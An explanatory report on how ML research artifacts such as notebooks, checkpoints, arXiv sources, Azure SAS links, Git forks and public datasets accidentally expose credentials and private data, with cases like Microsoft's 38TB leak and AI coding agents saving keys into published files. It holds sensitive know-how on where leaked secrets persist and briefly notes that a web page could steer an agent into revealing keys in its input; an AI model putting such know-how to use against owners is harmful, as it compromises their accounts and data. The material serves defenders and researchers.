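# Accidental Exposure Through Shared Research Artifacts in Machine Learning

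## What researchers publish and what can leak with it

In machine learning, a research artifact is anything people publish as research or alongside it, such as a dataset, a trained model, code, a web demonstration, or the source files of a paper. Accidental exposure happens when an artifact contains something its publisher didn't mean to make public. This may be a working password, a folder of private files, personal data about study participants, or a model its makers had decided not to release.

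Machine learning researchers share so much that there are many opportunities for accidental exposure. The company Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, a public site that hosts models, datasets and demo applications. It held over 2.1 million models when Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues compared the main hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). Researchers also tend to post their papers before peer review, usually on arXiv, a free repository that receives more than 20,000 preprints a month across all its subjects, according to Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026). Most of what researchers upload is material they meant to share, but the risk of exposure arises because private material is kept so close to it.

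### One project, from storage to model card

A hypothetical university group wants a model that transcribes spoken Frisian. It has recordings from a few hundred volunteers, rented computing time, and a doctoral student who does most of the work.

The recordings go into a storage bucket, a container for files on a cloud provider's servers. The group means to share the audio clips and their transcripts, but the bucket also holds a spreadsheet linking each clip to a volunteer's name and phone number, a backup of the student's laptop, and half-finished models that accumulate during training. Hugging Face (2026) introduced its own buckets for this sort of working material, files that change often and that nobody has yet decided to publish. An owner can make such a bucket public or private. If the group makes this bucket public to share the audio, it also publishes the volunteers' phone numbers.

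To read a private bucket, the student's programs need a secret, or credential, which is a string that grants access to a system. Passwords, API keys and access tokens are all secrets. Programs send API keys and access tokens to a service to show whose account they are using.

The student explores the data in a notebook, a file in Jupyter's format that keeps text, source code, output and metadata together. The group wants to publish the analysis, but the saved output contains whatever the code printed. *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, the security company Wiz's report on its month-long search of public code, describes a developer who correctly loaded a key from outside the notebook but then printed the configuration to check it, which saved the key in the output. Error messages in the output can also reveal how the files and network on the author's machine are set up.

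Training produces checkpoints, which are saved files or folders that hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Many checkpoints also hold what a program needs to resume training. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* lists this as the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the training schedule and the random number generator. Hugging Face's Trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and keeps all of them unless the user sets a limit. So the student ends up with forty checkpoints in a folder. The group wants to release one of them, but several of the others come from an early run on recordings whose speakers had agreed only to internal use.

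Then the student uploads the folder to the model hub. According to Hugging Face's *Upload files to the Hub*, the upload function sends everything in a folder except what the user filters out. It also skips version-control folders, and it applies a list of files to ignore only if that list is at the top level of the folder, not in a subfolder.

The next artifact is a demo application, a small program on the hub's servers that lets visitors try the model in a browser. Visitors are meant to see only a page with a record button, but the demo also has code, a container image (the packaged software in which it runs), logs, and a key for a paid translation service. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* warns developers against writing keys into the code and describes two places for settings: "variables", which anyone can view and which pass to every copy of the demo, and "secrets", for credentials.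 Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined demos on three platforms and found keys in code, in container images and in logs that outsiders could read. Some of the developers had stored their keys as secrets, but their programs then printed them. A demo can also contain private weights, prompts and proprietary logic, and in March 2026 Hugging Face added a setting that hides these while keeping the demo's address public.

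The group writes its paper in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and posts it on arXiv, which asks for the source files and publishes them with the PDF. arXiv explains in *Why Submit the TeX/LaTeX Source?* that one reason is accessibility, since source files can be converted into web pages that visually impaired readers can use. But the source also contains the co-authors' comments to each other, figures they dropped, and perhaps a link to the shared document where they answered the reviewers. arXiv suggests that authors remove any comments they would find embarrassing.

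Last, the student writes a model card, the document that accompanies a model and describes how it was made and tested, its uses and its limits. The card needs a few lines of example code, which the student copies from a working script that includes the token it needs to run. Model cards are written in Markdown, a plain-text format. In Wiz's ranking of file types by the working secrets found in them, notebooks came first by a wide margin and Markdown came sixth.

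### Scope, live secrets and revocation

The harm a leaked token can do depends first on its scope, meaning which files or services it gives access to and whether its holder may read, write or administer them. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, a "read" token gives access to every repository its owner can read, including private ones and those of organizations the owner belongs to. A "write" token also lets its holder change whatever the owner can change. A "fine-grained" token can be limited to a single model. Suppose the student has write access to the group's account and put a write token in the model card because it was already on the laptop. Anyone who reads the card can now download the group's private models and replace its published ones. A fine-grained token for the one model would have been enough. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) made the narrower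 choice easier by adding ready-made options, from read-only to full access, with a summary of what each allows.

The risk from a leaked token also depends on whether it still works. A live secret is a leaked credential that its provider still accepts. Secret scanners, programs that search files for strings that look like credentials, can often check this automatically. Hugging Face scans every upload this way and emails the owner only about secrets that pass the test. A failed test doesn't prove that a secret is safe, however. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* warns that a network error can make a working key look invalid.

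The remedy is to have the provider revoke the credential, which stops every copy from working. Rotation means revoking a credential and issuing a replacement. Hugging Face lets anyone who finds one of its tokens submit it for revocation, and it notifies the owner by email.

Revoking a leaked key prevents further use but doesn't undo what somebody did with it while it was live. No provider can disable copies of volunteers' phone numbers or unreleased checkpoints that a stranger has already downloaded. A leaked key with a very wide scope can therefore do less harm than one misplaced spreadsheet, if somebody notices the key in time.

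### Accident, release and theft

People use the word "leak" for events that have little in common, so it helps to ask who decided to share what. When the Frisian group posts its finished checkpoint for anyone to download, it is making a deliberate open release. It wants strangers to run and alter the model. Some owners instead choose a gated release, which requires users to apply or accept terms before downloading.

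In a theft, by contrast, an intruder gets into something that its owner had kept closed. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorized access to secrets that developers had stored for their demos but had not published, and advised them to rotate their credentials. Gu and colleagues describe this as an intrusion that compromised several users' secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) rightly describes it more cautiously, because the disclosure does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret within reach.

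Accidental exposure happens when a publisher who has every right to publish puts out more than intended, without anyone having to break in. This report covers release and theft only where they relate to accidental exposure. For example, a person who finds the student's token and uses it to copy the group's private models commits a theft that began as an accident, and a user who accepts the terms of a gated release and then reposts the weights turns a limited release into an open one.

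### Four causes

The student's mistakes have four causes, and real incidents sort under the same four, often under more than one at a time.

Access can be broader than the publisher intended. A research group may choose the right files to share but provide a link or key that also opens others. Microsoft's AI researchers did this with a download link to cloud storage. An overly broad access token causes the same problem, as does a platform setting that lets any user read a demo's logs. Checking the published files won't reveal these mistakes because they are in the permissions.

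Publishing tools also include files by default. The training software keeps every checkpoint, the upload function sends the whole folder, and arXiv distributes the archive that the author packed. Any file a researcher forgets to exclude is therefore published. Pennekamp and colleagues found 12 million files in arXiv's sources that the papers did not need. Many were just unused template files, but 74 submissions contained complete version-control repositories, including their editing history.

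Choosing files carefully does not prevent leaks when people have written secrets into the content itself, as in the notebook's output and the model card's example. A self-leak occurs when the owner of a credential publishes it. In a scraped leak, the credential was already exposed elsewhere and entered a dataset when someone collected public web pages or code, so the dataset's publisher probably does not know the owner. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey counted 221,303 live credentials in public datasets, most of which came from scraped leaks.

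Finally, deleting a secret from the current version of an artifact may leave it in older versions and other people's copies. Model and dataset repositories on Hugging Face keep the history of their files (buckets do not), so a token that the student deletes from the card today is still in yesterday's version. Under arXiv's policy in *Submission Version Availability*, every public version is part of the scientific record, and authors may not remove it. Pennekamp and colleagues found a paper whose first version contained many valid login tokens in unused files. The authors posted a corrected version, but the old source stayed available to anyone who asked for it. Other people's copies are even harder to track down. Underhill (2025) reported in *65% of Leading AI Companies Found Leaking Secrets on GitHub* that the keys Wiz found at AI companies were often in deleted forks, which are copies of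 a code repository that someone made and later removed.

### Who does the measuring

Much of the measurement comes from security firms that sell scanners and so benefit from large counts, chiefly Wiz and Truffle Security, where Ayrey works. Wiz also acknowledges that its search was not a systematic study, and it withheld its full method for choosing what to scan. The best-known figure of this type comes from GitGuardian, another scanner company, which counted 23.8 million secrets in code that people posted publicly during 2024 on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* calls this figure "a vendor measurement, not a census". The total depends on what the detector recognizes, what the firm calls a secret, and how it treats duplicates.

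Academic studies now examine some of the same leaks. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) conducted the first large-scale study of secrets on GitHub, scanning new public code for nearly six months and searching a snapshot of 13% of its open-source repositories. Pennekamp and colleagues analyzed the source files of all 2.7 million arXiv papers that have them, and Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 demo applications. The academics are more open about their errors. Gu and colleagues' software flagged 936 demos as possibly writing their developers' secrets into logs. The researchers checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94. At that rate, about 180 of the 936 would be real leaks. Wiz and Truffle Security avoid most such false alarms by testing whether each credential works, so their counts of live secrets are more reliable than counts of strings that look like keys.

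## Download links that open private storage

In July 2020, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues at Microsoft and MIT published *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They found that image-recognition models trained to withstand small, misleading changes to a picture are often a better starting point for new tasks than ordinary models, despite being less accurate on the original task. The researchers put their code in a public GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer and their models in storage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so that others could build on the result. The repository included a link for downloading the models.

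The same link opened everything else in the storage account. Wiz found the exposure almost three years later, while scanning the internet for badly configured storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held 38 terabytes of private data besides the models, including backups of two employees' work computers. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees on Teams, Microsoft's chat program.

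The link first appeared in the repository on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone changed the date to 6 October 2051. Wiz doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is that readers could no longer download the models. Wiz reported the link to Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later, 1,069 days after it first appeared. If the link had not been extended, the exposure would have ended after 442 days. Microsoft put a replacement link in the repository on 7 July. Wiz disclosed the incident on 18 September, and Microsoft (2023) published its own account the same day.

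### How a shared access signature works

An Azure storage account holds files in containers, Azure's version of buckets, and can also hold shared drives, message queues and tables. Each account has two secret keys, and either one gives full access to everything in the account. An owner can share some files without handing over a key by creating a shared access signature, or SAS, a string that is usually attached to a web address and grants access to anyone who has it. The link to the image-recognition models included a SAS.

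A SAS has three main settings: its scope (which parts of the storage it opens), its permissions (whether the holder may read, write, delete or list files) and its expiry date. The link in Microsoft's repository was far too permissive on all three, as it opened the whole account, gave full control and would have worked for another 28 years.

To make an account-level SAS, the owner first chooses the settings. The owner's computer then writes them out as text in a fixed order and combines the text with the account key to calculate a short code, the signature. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* gives the calculation, which in simplified form is:

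signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key; account name, permissions, services, resource types, start, expiry, …)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard formula for computing the signature from the settings and the key. Nobody can work out the right signature without the key, and changing any setting changes the signature. The computer adds the settings and the signature to the web address to complete the link. When someone opens the link, Azure recalculates the signature with its own copy of the key. Azure accepts the request if the two signatures match and the settings allow it.

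Azure therefore doesn't need or keep a list of existing links. The signing happens on the owner's computer, so an administrator can't look up how many links people have made, what they open or where they have been shared. An administrator who checked the storage account in this case would have seen that it was set to private. The expiry date is also part of the signed text, so nobody can extend an existing link of this type. Whoever "changed" the date in October 2021 must have made a new link, and could have given it a narrower scope at the same time.

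The lack of a list also makes a leaked link hard to cancel. The only way to revoke an account-level SAS is to replace the key that signed it, which disables every other link signed with that key and breaks every program that uses the key. An administrator who doesn't know which links exist can't tell beforehand what will stop working.

### Account, service and user-delegation signatures

Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* compares Azure's three types of SAS. The researchers used an account SAS, the broadest type. Its settings can restrict access to certain storage services and kinds of resource, but not to a particular container or file, so the researchers needed a different type to limit the link to the models.

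| | Account SAS | Service SAS | User-delegation SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What signs it | The account key | The account key | A temporary key obtained through a user's sign-in |
| What it can open | One or more storage services across the account | Resources in one service, such as a container or a single file | Containers, folders or files in file storage only |
| Longest lifetime | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Seven days |
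| How to revoke it | Replace the account key | Delete its stored access policy, if it has one; otherwise replace the account key | Revoke the credentials of the user who created it |

A stored access policy is a set of rules that Azure keeps on its servers. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* explains that a service SAS can refer to such a policy instead of carrying its own dates and permissions. The owner can then move the expiry date earlier or withdraw permissions after sending the link. Deleting the policy immediately stops every link that refers to it. Each container can have up to five policies. Account and user-delegation signatures can't use them.

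When people need a SAS, Microsoft recommends the user-delegation type. It doesn't depend on the account key, and its holder can never do more than the user who created it could. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* gives seven days as the signing key's maximum lifetime, and a link stops working when its key expires. For the other types, owners can set a maximum lifetime across an account, which Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* says they can either recommend or enforce.

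These short lifetimes suit a contractor who needs a file this afternoon, but not a research paper, whose readers may want the models years later. After the incident, Microsoft advised keeping SAS links to an hour or less, which is too short for a published download link. Of the three types, a read-only service SAS for one container, with a stored access policy, comes closest to what the researchers needed. Wiz recommends this type for sharing with outsiders, along with a separate storage account for public files. Either measure would have kept the backups private, as long as nobody had stored them with the models.

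### Write access to shared model files

Reading the private files would have harmed Microsoft and its employees. The link also let its holder overwrite and delete files, which put people who downloaded the models at risk too.

The model files used a format based on pickle, Python's standard way of saving an object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which can include arbitrary code that runs when someone loads the file. A stranger with the link could have replaced the models with files that took over the computer of anyone who loaded them. Other researchers had good reason to trust the downloads because the link came from Microsoft's repository.

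Wiz wrote that this could have infected every user who trusted the repository. That is the worst case, since the risk also depends on how people load the files. PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, has a restricted mode that accepts only numeric arrays and simple data types from a pickle file. This helps, but Digregorio and colleagues warn against relying on such protections. They examined loading methods that developers present as secure and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a model file run an attacker's code. Some of the flaws were in a "safe mode" that used a plain-data format instead of pickle. Even a perfectly safe loader wouldn't stop someone with write access from altering the weights so that the model loaded normally but gave wrong answers.

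Neither company reported that anyone had tampered with the models. Microsoft also didn't say whether it had compared them with the originals.

The same mistake has turned up in ordinary software. In April 2025 Trend Micro reported that overly broad SAS tokens could have let outsiders replace the downloads for PC Manager, a Microsoft utility for Windows. Outsiders can also take over a download without a leaked credential if its owner gives up the storage but leaves the links in place. The security company watchTowr took over about 150 abandoned Amazon buckets for a total of $420.85, according to SANS NewsBites' *Abandoned AWS S3 Buckets Threaten Supply Chain* (2025). The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months, including requests for software updates and unsigned programs. An attacker who had taken them over could have responded with malicious files. A model download link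 that points to an abandoned bucket carries the same risk.

### Microsoft's account and Wiz's

Microsoft said that the incident exposed no customer data and put none of its other internal services at risk. It described the exposed information as belonging to two former employees and their workstations. Wiz's figure of 359 employees is compatible with that description because the Teams messages were conversations between those two people and their colleagues. Microsoft's description is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that the backups contained several hundred people's messages.

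Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, so it isn't obvious why those services were not at risk, and Microsoft didn't explain. The passwords may have been out of date, or other safeguards may have made them useless to an outsider.

It is also uncertain whether anyone else used the link. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, told a reporter that "practically anyone" could have found and exploited it. When the same reporter asked Microsoft whether anyone besides Wiz had taken data, a spokesperson replied that the company's investigation "did not identify any other unintended access", as TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data* reports. This is weak evidence that nobody else got in, because the link had been public for almost three years and Microsoft didn't say how much of that time its investigation covered. Microsoft may not have had records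 for the whole period, since Azure logs the use of SAS links only if the owner turns logging on for that storage account, and Wiz notes that Azure's standard usage statistics go back no more than 93 days.

The two companies also disagreed about the cause. Microsoft said that an employee had shared an overly permissive token and that there was no vulnerability in Azure Storage or the SAS feature. Wiz also blamed the feature's design, because it lets people create powerful, long-lasting links that administrators can't see. Wiz had a commercial interest in this argument, but Microsoft's own training material now supports part of it. Microsoft writes there that SAS tokens have "a critical weakness", because the owner can't revoke one without replacing the account key unless the token refers to a stored policy.

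Microsoft's regular scan of its public repositories had flagged this link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

### Similar cases in 2025 and 2026

Few closely comparable cases from 2025 or 2026 are on the public record. Several incidents resemble Microsoft's in some ways, but none of the well-documented ones involved a dataset or model download link that also opened the publisher's private storage.

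The closest parallels to Microsoft's link are those left in the source files of papers. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of comments in preprint source files, found nearly 650 links that let anyone view or edit private files on services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Most of the shared documents allowed editing, probably because co-authors had been working on them together. The study describes unreleased datasets and model weights among the private material behind such links. These authors had never meant to give readers the links, whereas Microsoft's researchers published theirs on purpose but misjudged what it opened.

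Credentials inside published datasets can also open private storage. In the scan of Hugging Face's public datasets, Ayrey found 907 working Amazon keys that could list their owners' storage buckets. The largest accounts held 51.7 terabytes in buckets set to block public access. This is more than Microsoft exposed, but it is spread over several accounts, and Ayrey checked its size but not its contents. All the cloud keys that Ayrey could trace to an owner had leaked elsewhere and then been scraped into the datasets.

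Two AI companies exposed files in 2026 through storage unrelated to a research release. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including details of an unreleased model, open to the public in the system behind its website. The system made every upload public unless someone marked it private. Anthropic blamed human error and said the files were drafts that didn't involve its AI systems or customer data. In October, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a leak of users' private chats and business documents from 302.ai, a service offering access to many AI models.

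Close matches may be scarce because researchers rarely make this mistake, or because outsiders rarely detect it. Surveys of open storage would miss it. The largest recent one, by the company Mysterium VPN, counted 19.6 billion files in 535,480 buckets that anyone could list (Paganini, 2026, *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet*). Microsoft's storage account would not have appeared in that count, because only people with the link could access it.

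Outsiders who find such a link are also less free to investigate it. In comments that Trend Micro published, Microsoft told researchers that using a token to reach other people's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays for reports of security flaws. It asked them to report suspicious links without testing them. This protects the people whose files are exposed, but researchers who follow the rule can't produce an inventory like the one Wiz published in 2023, so for many such links only the owner will ever know which files were exposed.

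## Notebooks, code repositories and deleted history

A key in a published notebook is easier to find than an overly broad storage link, because anyone who opens the file can read it. A notebook consists of cells, and the file keeps the output from the last time the author ran each one, so readers can see the results without running anything. According to Jupyter's description of the format, the output of a failed cell includes the error's name, its message and a traceback, which lists the steps that led to the error.

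A key can get into a notebook file in four ways. The author may type it into a cell, in the code or in a comment. The code may print it, and a notebook also displays a variable's value if the last line of a cell is just the variable's name. A diagnostic function that lists a program's settings may include the key. An error message may repeat it, for instance when a program puts the key in a web address and the request fails. In its month-long scan of public code, Wiz found keys that people had typed, printed or listed with diagnostic functions, but it doesn't describe any in error messages.

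Suppose the student on the Frisian project uses the translation service from a notebook. The student stores the key in an environment variable, a named value that the computer passes to a program, so it never appears in the code. The student then checks that the settings have loaded:

```python
import os
config = {"language": "Frisian", "api_key": os.environ["TRANSLATE_KEY"]}
print(config)
```

This code is safe to publish. But once the student runs the cell and saves the notebook, the file also contains the output (slightly simplified here, with a made-up key):

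```json
"outputs": [
  {"output_type": "stream",
   "text": "{'language': 'Frisian', 'api_key': 'NOT-A-REAL-KEY'}"}
]
```

A colleague who reviewed only the code would conclude that the student had handled the key correctly. A guest post on GitGuardian's blog about handling keys contains the same mistake. It recommends fetching keys from a secret manager, a service that stores them centrally, but its sample code ends by printing the fetched secret.

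Clearing a notebook's output before publication would remove the student's key, but not a key typed into the code. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built around, doesn't make it easy to enforce clearing the output. Wiz points out that Git's list of files to ignore can exclude a whole notebook but not just its output.

### Wiz's month-long scan

Wiz scanned thousands of public repositories and found hundreds of working credentials. It chose repositories with a lot of development activity, which turned up more secrets than the usual method of choosing popular ones. About 20% of the organizations it checked had exposed secrets, but this figure is a poor estimate for companies in general because of how Wiz chose the repositories.

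Wiz found the most secrets in notebooks, but it doesn't say how many files of each type it scanned, so its ranking doesn't show how likely any one notebook is to contain a secret. The most common secrets in notebooks were Hugging Face tokens, followed by keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and for Weights & Biases, which researchers use to track their training runs.

Across all file types, three of the five most common kinds of working secret, and five of the top ten, were for AI services. (Wiz's summary gives four of the top five, but its detailed results give three.) Wiz had not targeted AI projects, but it looks for many AI keys that other scanners miss, so a different tool might have found a smaller share.

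About a third of the secrets belonged to personal projects. Wiz says the rest were split equally between companies, company employees, startups, open-source projects, and research or university projects, so research accounted for roughly 13% of the total. About 40% of the secrets could affect a company. Of these, 56% were in employees' personal repositories, where a company that scans only its own account would miss them. That figure is hard to reconcile with the equal split, which would put employees' share of the company-related secrets at only a third. Perhaps some of the startups' secrets were in personal repositories too.

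### The Forbes AI 50

Wiz's next study, *Exposure Report*, examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. GitHub, the companies themselves and other security firms already scan current public code, so Wiz concentrated on places that ordinary scans miss. It searched forks, deleted forks, old versions of files, and gists, which are snippets of code posted on GitHub outside any project. It also searched workflow logs, the records of automated jobs such as tests. A job that prints a key leaves a copy in its log, even if the key isn't in the project's files. Wiz also searched the public repositories of people it had identified as members of the companies' GitHub organizations or contributors to their code.

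Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies with a GitHub presence, or about 30 companies. SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* also limits the figure to companies on GitHub. One company with a leak had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Wiz found no leaks at another company with 60 public repositories and 28 members, and it credits that company's handling of secrets.

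A company counted towards the 65% even if it had leaked only one minor key, but some of the leaks were clearly serious. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, had leaked keys for managing its organization's account on its own monitoring service. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-generation software, had leaked a key to its enterprise service. Both companies fixed the problem promptly, but almost half of Wiz's reports to companies reached no one or got no reply.

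The most important case for model security involved a company that Wiz doesn't name. Someone had left a Hugging Face token in a fork and then deleted the fork. The token still worked, and it gave access to about 1,000 private models. Wiz doesn't say whether someone with the token could change the models as well as download them, or whether anyone else had found it. Employees at the same company had leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed the training data for many private models.

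### Why deleting a file leaves it in Git

Git stores a project as a series of commits. Each commit records the state of every file at one moment and points to the commit before it. If the student deletes the notebook, Git adds a new commit without it, but the earlier commit still contains the notebook and the key. Anyone who clones the repository (downloads a full copy) normally gets the old commits too. Git keeps them so that people can go back to earlier work.

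To remove the notebook completely, the student has to rewrite the history from the commit where it first appeared. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and the identifier of the commit before it, so every later identifier changes too. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that a colleague with an old clone can restore the notebook by accident with a routine update, and that anyone else with an old clone can compare the two histories and quickly find what the student removed. The old commits may also remain available in forks, in GitHub's cached pages, and through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project.

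GitHub therefore advises revoking or rotating a leaked secret first, which it says may be enough. Nobody can revoke the volunteers' phone numbers, so the student would have to rewrite the repository's history and ask everyone with a copy to delete it.

### Deleted forks and formerly private code

Forks are especially hard to clean up because GitHub keeps a repository and its forks together in one network. When someone deletes a fork, its commits disappear from the normal pages, but anyone who has a commit's identifier can still open it through another repository in the network. In IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024), Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security says that users tend to think of a fork as a completely separate copy.

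Ayrey's colleague Leon showed in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that outsiders can discover these identifiers, which therefore don't protect the commits. Leon checked three frequently forked repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working keys in deleted forks. People seemed to have forked the code, typed a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork, so the keys probably belonged to these users rather than to the company.

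Deleting a repository doesn't make its commits inaccessible if a fork remains. Leon found that a major technology company had published a private key for an employee's GitHub account, which had extensive access to the company's code. The company immediately deleted the repository, but Leon could still open the commit with the key through an existing fork, even though the fork's owner had never copied that commit.

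A research group may develop a project in a private repository, keep a private fork for features it doesn't plan to release, and make the original repository public when its paper comes out. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, this publishes all of the repository's commits, including any previously pushed to its private forks. Only later changes to those forks stay private.

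Formerly private code is also more likely to contain secrets. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian attributes this to developers taking less care when they don't expect outsiders to read their code.

According to GitHub's instructions, an administrator can purge a commit once no branch, pull request or fork refers to it. Leon's claim that deleted data stays available "forever" is therefore slightly too strong, although in practice purging requires the cooperation of everyone who owns an affected fork.

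### Do AI coding tools raise the leak rate?

GitGuardian, which has the most data on this question, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. (It recalculated earlier years with a stricter filter for false alarms, so its 2024 total is now below the 23.8 million it first published.) Public commits grew faster, by about 43%, so secrets per commit fell slightly. Any effect of AI tools is therefore not visible in the overall rate.

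GitGuardian also examined commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a co-author. Over the year, the leak rate was 3.2% for these commits and 1.5% for all public commits. The monthly rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for people working without AI. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people. A yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than the peak monthly rate of 3.1%, so GitGuardian must have calculated the yearly and monthly figures differently, but it doesn't explain how.

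It is hard to tell how much of the difference the tool caused. From April, Claude Code's commits were on average about twice as long as other commits, so it may have leaked no more secrets per line of code than people did. Its users also changed. The number of its commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so most of its December users had probably not been using it in the spring. GitGuardian suggests that a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped reduce leaks after its release in late September, but the rate had peaked before then. GitGuardian also relies on labels in the commits to identify AI-written code, so it counts unlabeled AI-written code as human work.

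The data support a higher leak rate per commit in mid-2025, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the year. They don't establish that Claude Code caused the difference, and they don't cover tools used since.

### New places for keys

AI coding tools have had a clearer effect on where keys end up. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. Users list the services in a configuration file, often with a key for each. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked. ElevenLabs' enterprise key was in an MCP configuration file.

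Users often put keys in configuration files because setup instructions recommend it. GitGuardian and Wiz found guides that recommend writing keys directly into them for popular MCP servers, the programs that connect an agent to a service. Wiz says that even GitHub's official server had this problem. The servers' design also contributes. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without giving it a password.

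Agents can also save keys without the user noticing. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a new command, and a user who chooses "allow always" adds the exact command, including any key in it, to a settings file in the project folder. npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, doesn't exclude this file by default when a developer publishes a project. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*, by the security company Lakera, reports that 428 of about 46,500 npm packages contained the file, and that 33 files in 30 packages held credentials. Some of the credentials were Hugging Face tokens, and others would have let a stranger publish new versions of a package.

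TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls these credentials live, but Lakera doesn't say it tested them, and some were only passwords for test accounts. Fewer than one package in 1,000 was affected. Still, Claude Code's role is much clearer here than in GitGuardian's comparison, because it copied the keys itself into a file that most developers never open.

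### Credentials in agent skills

People also publish "skills" for agents, which are folders of instructions and code for a particular task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a large marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of careless credential handling, ran the suspicious skills with fake keys, and reviewed the results by hand. They found problems in 520 skills (3.1%), of which 83 were malicious and 437 handled credentials carelessly.

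Only 107 skills, about 0.6% of the sample, had credentials written into their files. Most of the others put their users' credentials at risk instead. The main cause was debugging code, left in by mistake, that printed a key. In an ordinary program, only the person running it might see this output. An agent adds it to its language model's input, so someone who can influence the agent, for example through a web page it visits, may be able to get it to reveal the key.

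Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance, such as a mention of Claude or Copilot, in the commit messages for 72% of the cases with hardcoded credentials. They suggest that AI coding assistants may be spreading insecure habits. This is weak evidence, because they don't report how often the same signs appear in AI agent skills without leaks, and people who write these skills probably use AI to write most of their code.

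The researchers reported the problems, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hard-coded credentials. But more than 50 forks still contained credentials that developers had removed from the original repositories.

Repository scans can find keys in a skill's files, but they can miss keys that an agent reveals while running, because that output may not be saved. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) identifies this gap and a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions. For such a benchmark, researchers could give the same tasks to people with and without an agent, which would separate the agent's effect from differences between its users.

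## Public datasets that carry live credentials and personal data

People who train language models collect web pages and public code in bulk, along with any keys in them. Suppose the student on the Frisian project publishes the notebook with the translation key on GitHub, and somebody then copies GitHub's public code into a training dataset. The dataset will still contain the key after the student deletes the notebook.

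In 2025, Truffle Security searched for such keys in a web archive that many training datasets start from. In 2026, it searched the public datasets on Hugging Face.

### The Common Crawl scan

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly saves a large part of the public web and lets anyone download the result. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes a scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which holds 400 terabytes of compressed data from 2.67 billion pages. Twenty servers downloaded the archive in 90,000 pieces, unpacked each piece and searched it with TruffleHog, a tool that detects secrets such as API keys and passwords.

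The scan found 11,908 live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. Most of the secrets (63%) were on more than one page. One key, for a service that rates how walkable an address is, appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Some software firms had put the same key in several clients' websites. The most common secrets were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Developers had written these keys into the pages themselves, so every visitor's browser downloaded them.

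The title overstates what the scan found. Leon says that DeepSeek trains on Common Crawl, but the scan covered the raw archive, and outsiders can't see what DeepSeek keeps after filtering. The scan is better evidence of what any developer needs to filter out of Common Crawl before training on it.

### Scanning Hugging Face's public datasets

The 2026 scan covered 7.6 petabytes in 186.9 million files, about 19 times as much data. Ayrey reports that Truffle Security copied about 815,000 dataset repositories, including every branch. Many datasets use compressed or binary formats in which a text search would miss a key, so the company first converted tables, archives and similar files to plain text. TruffleHog then searched the text and tested each match with its provider. Ayrey counted each distinct live credential once.

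The total of 221,303 live credentials is probably too low. The scan finished cleanly on only about 670,000 of the repositories, and Ayrey doesn't say how much of the other 145,000 it covered. TruffleHog also misses credentials that don't match one of its patterns.

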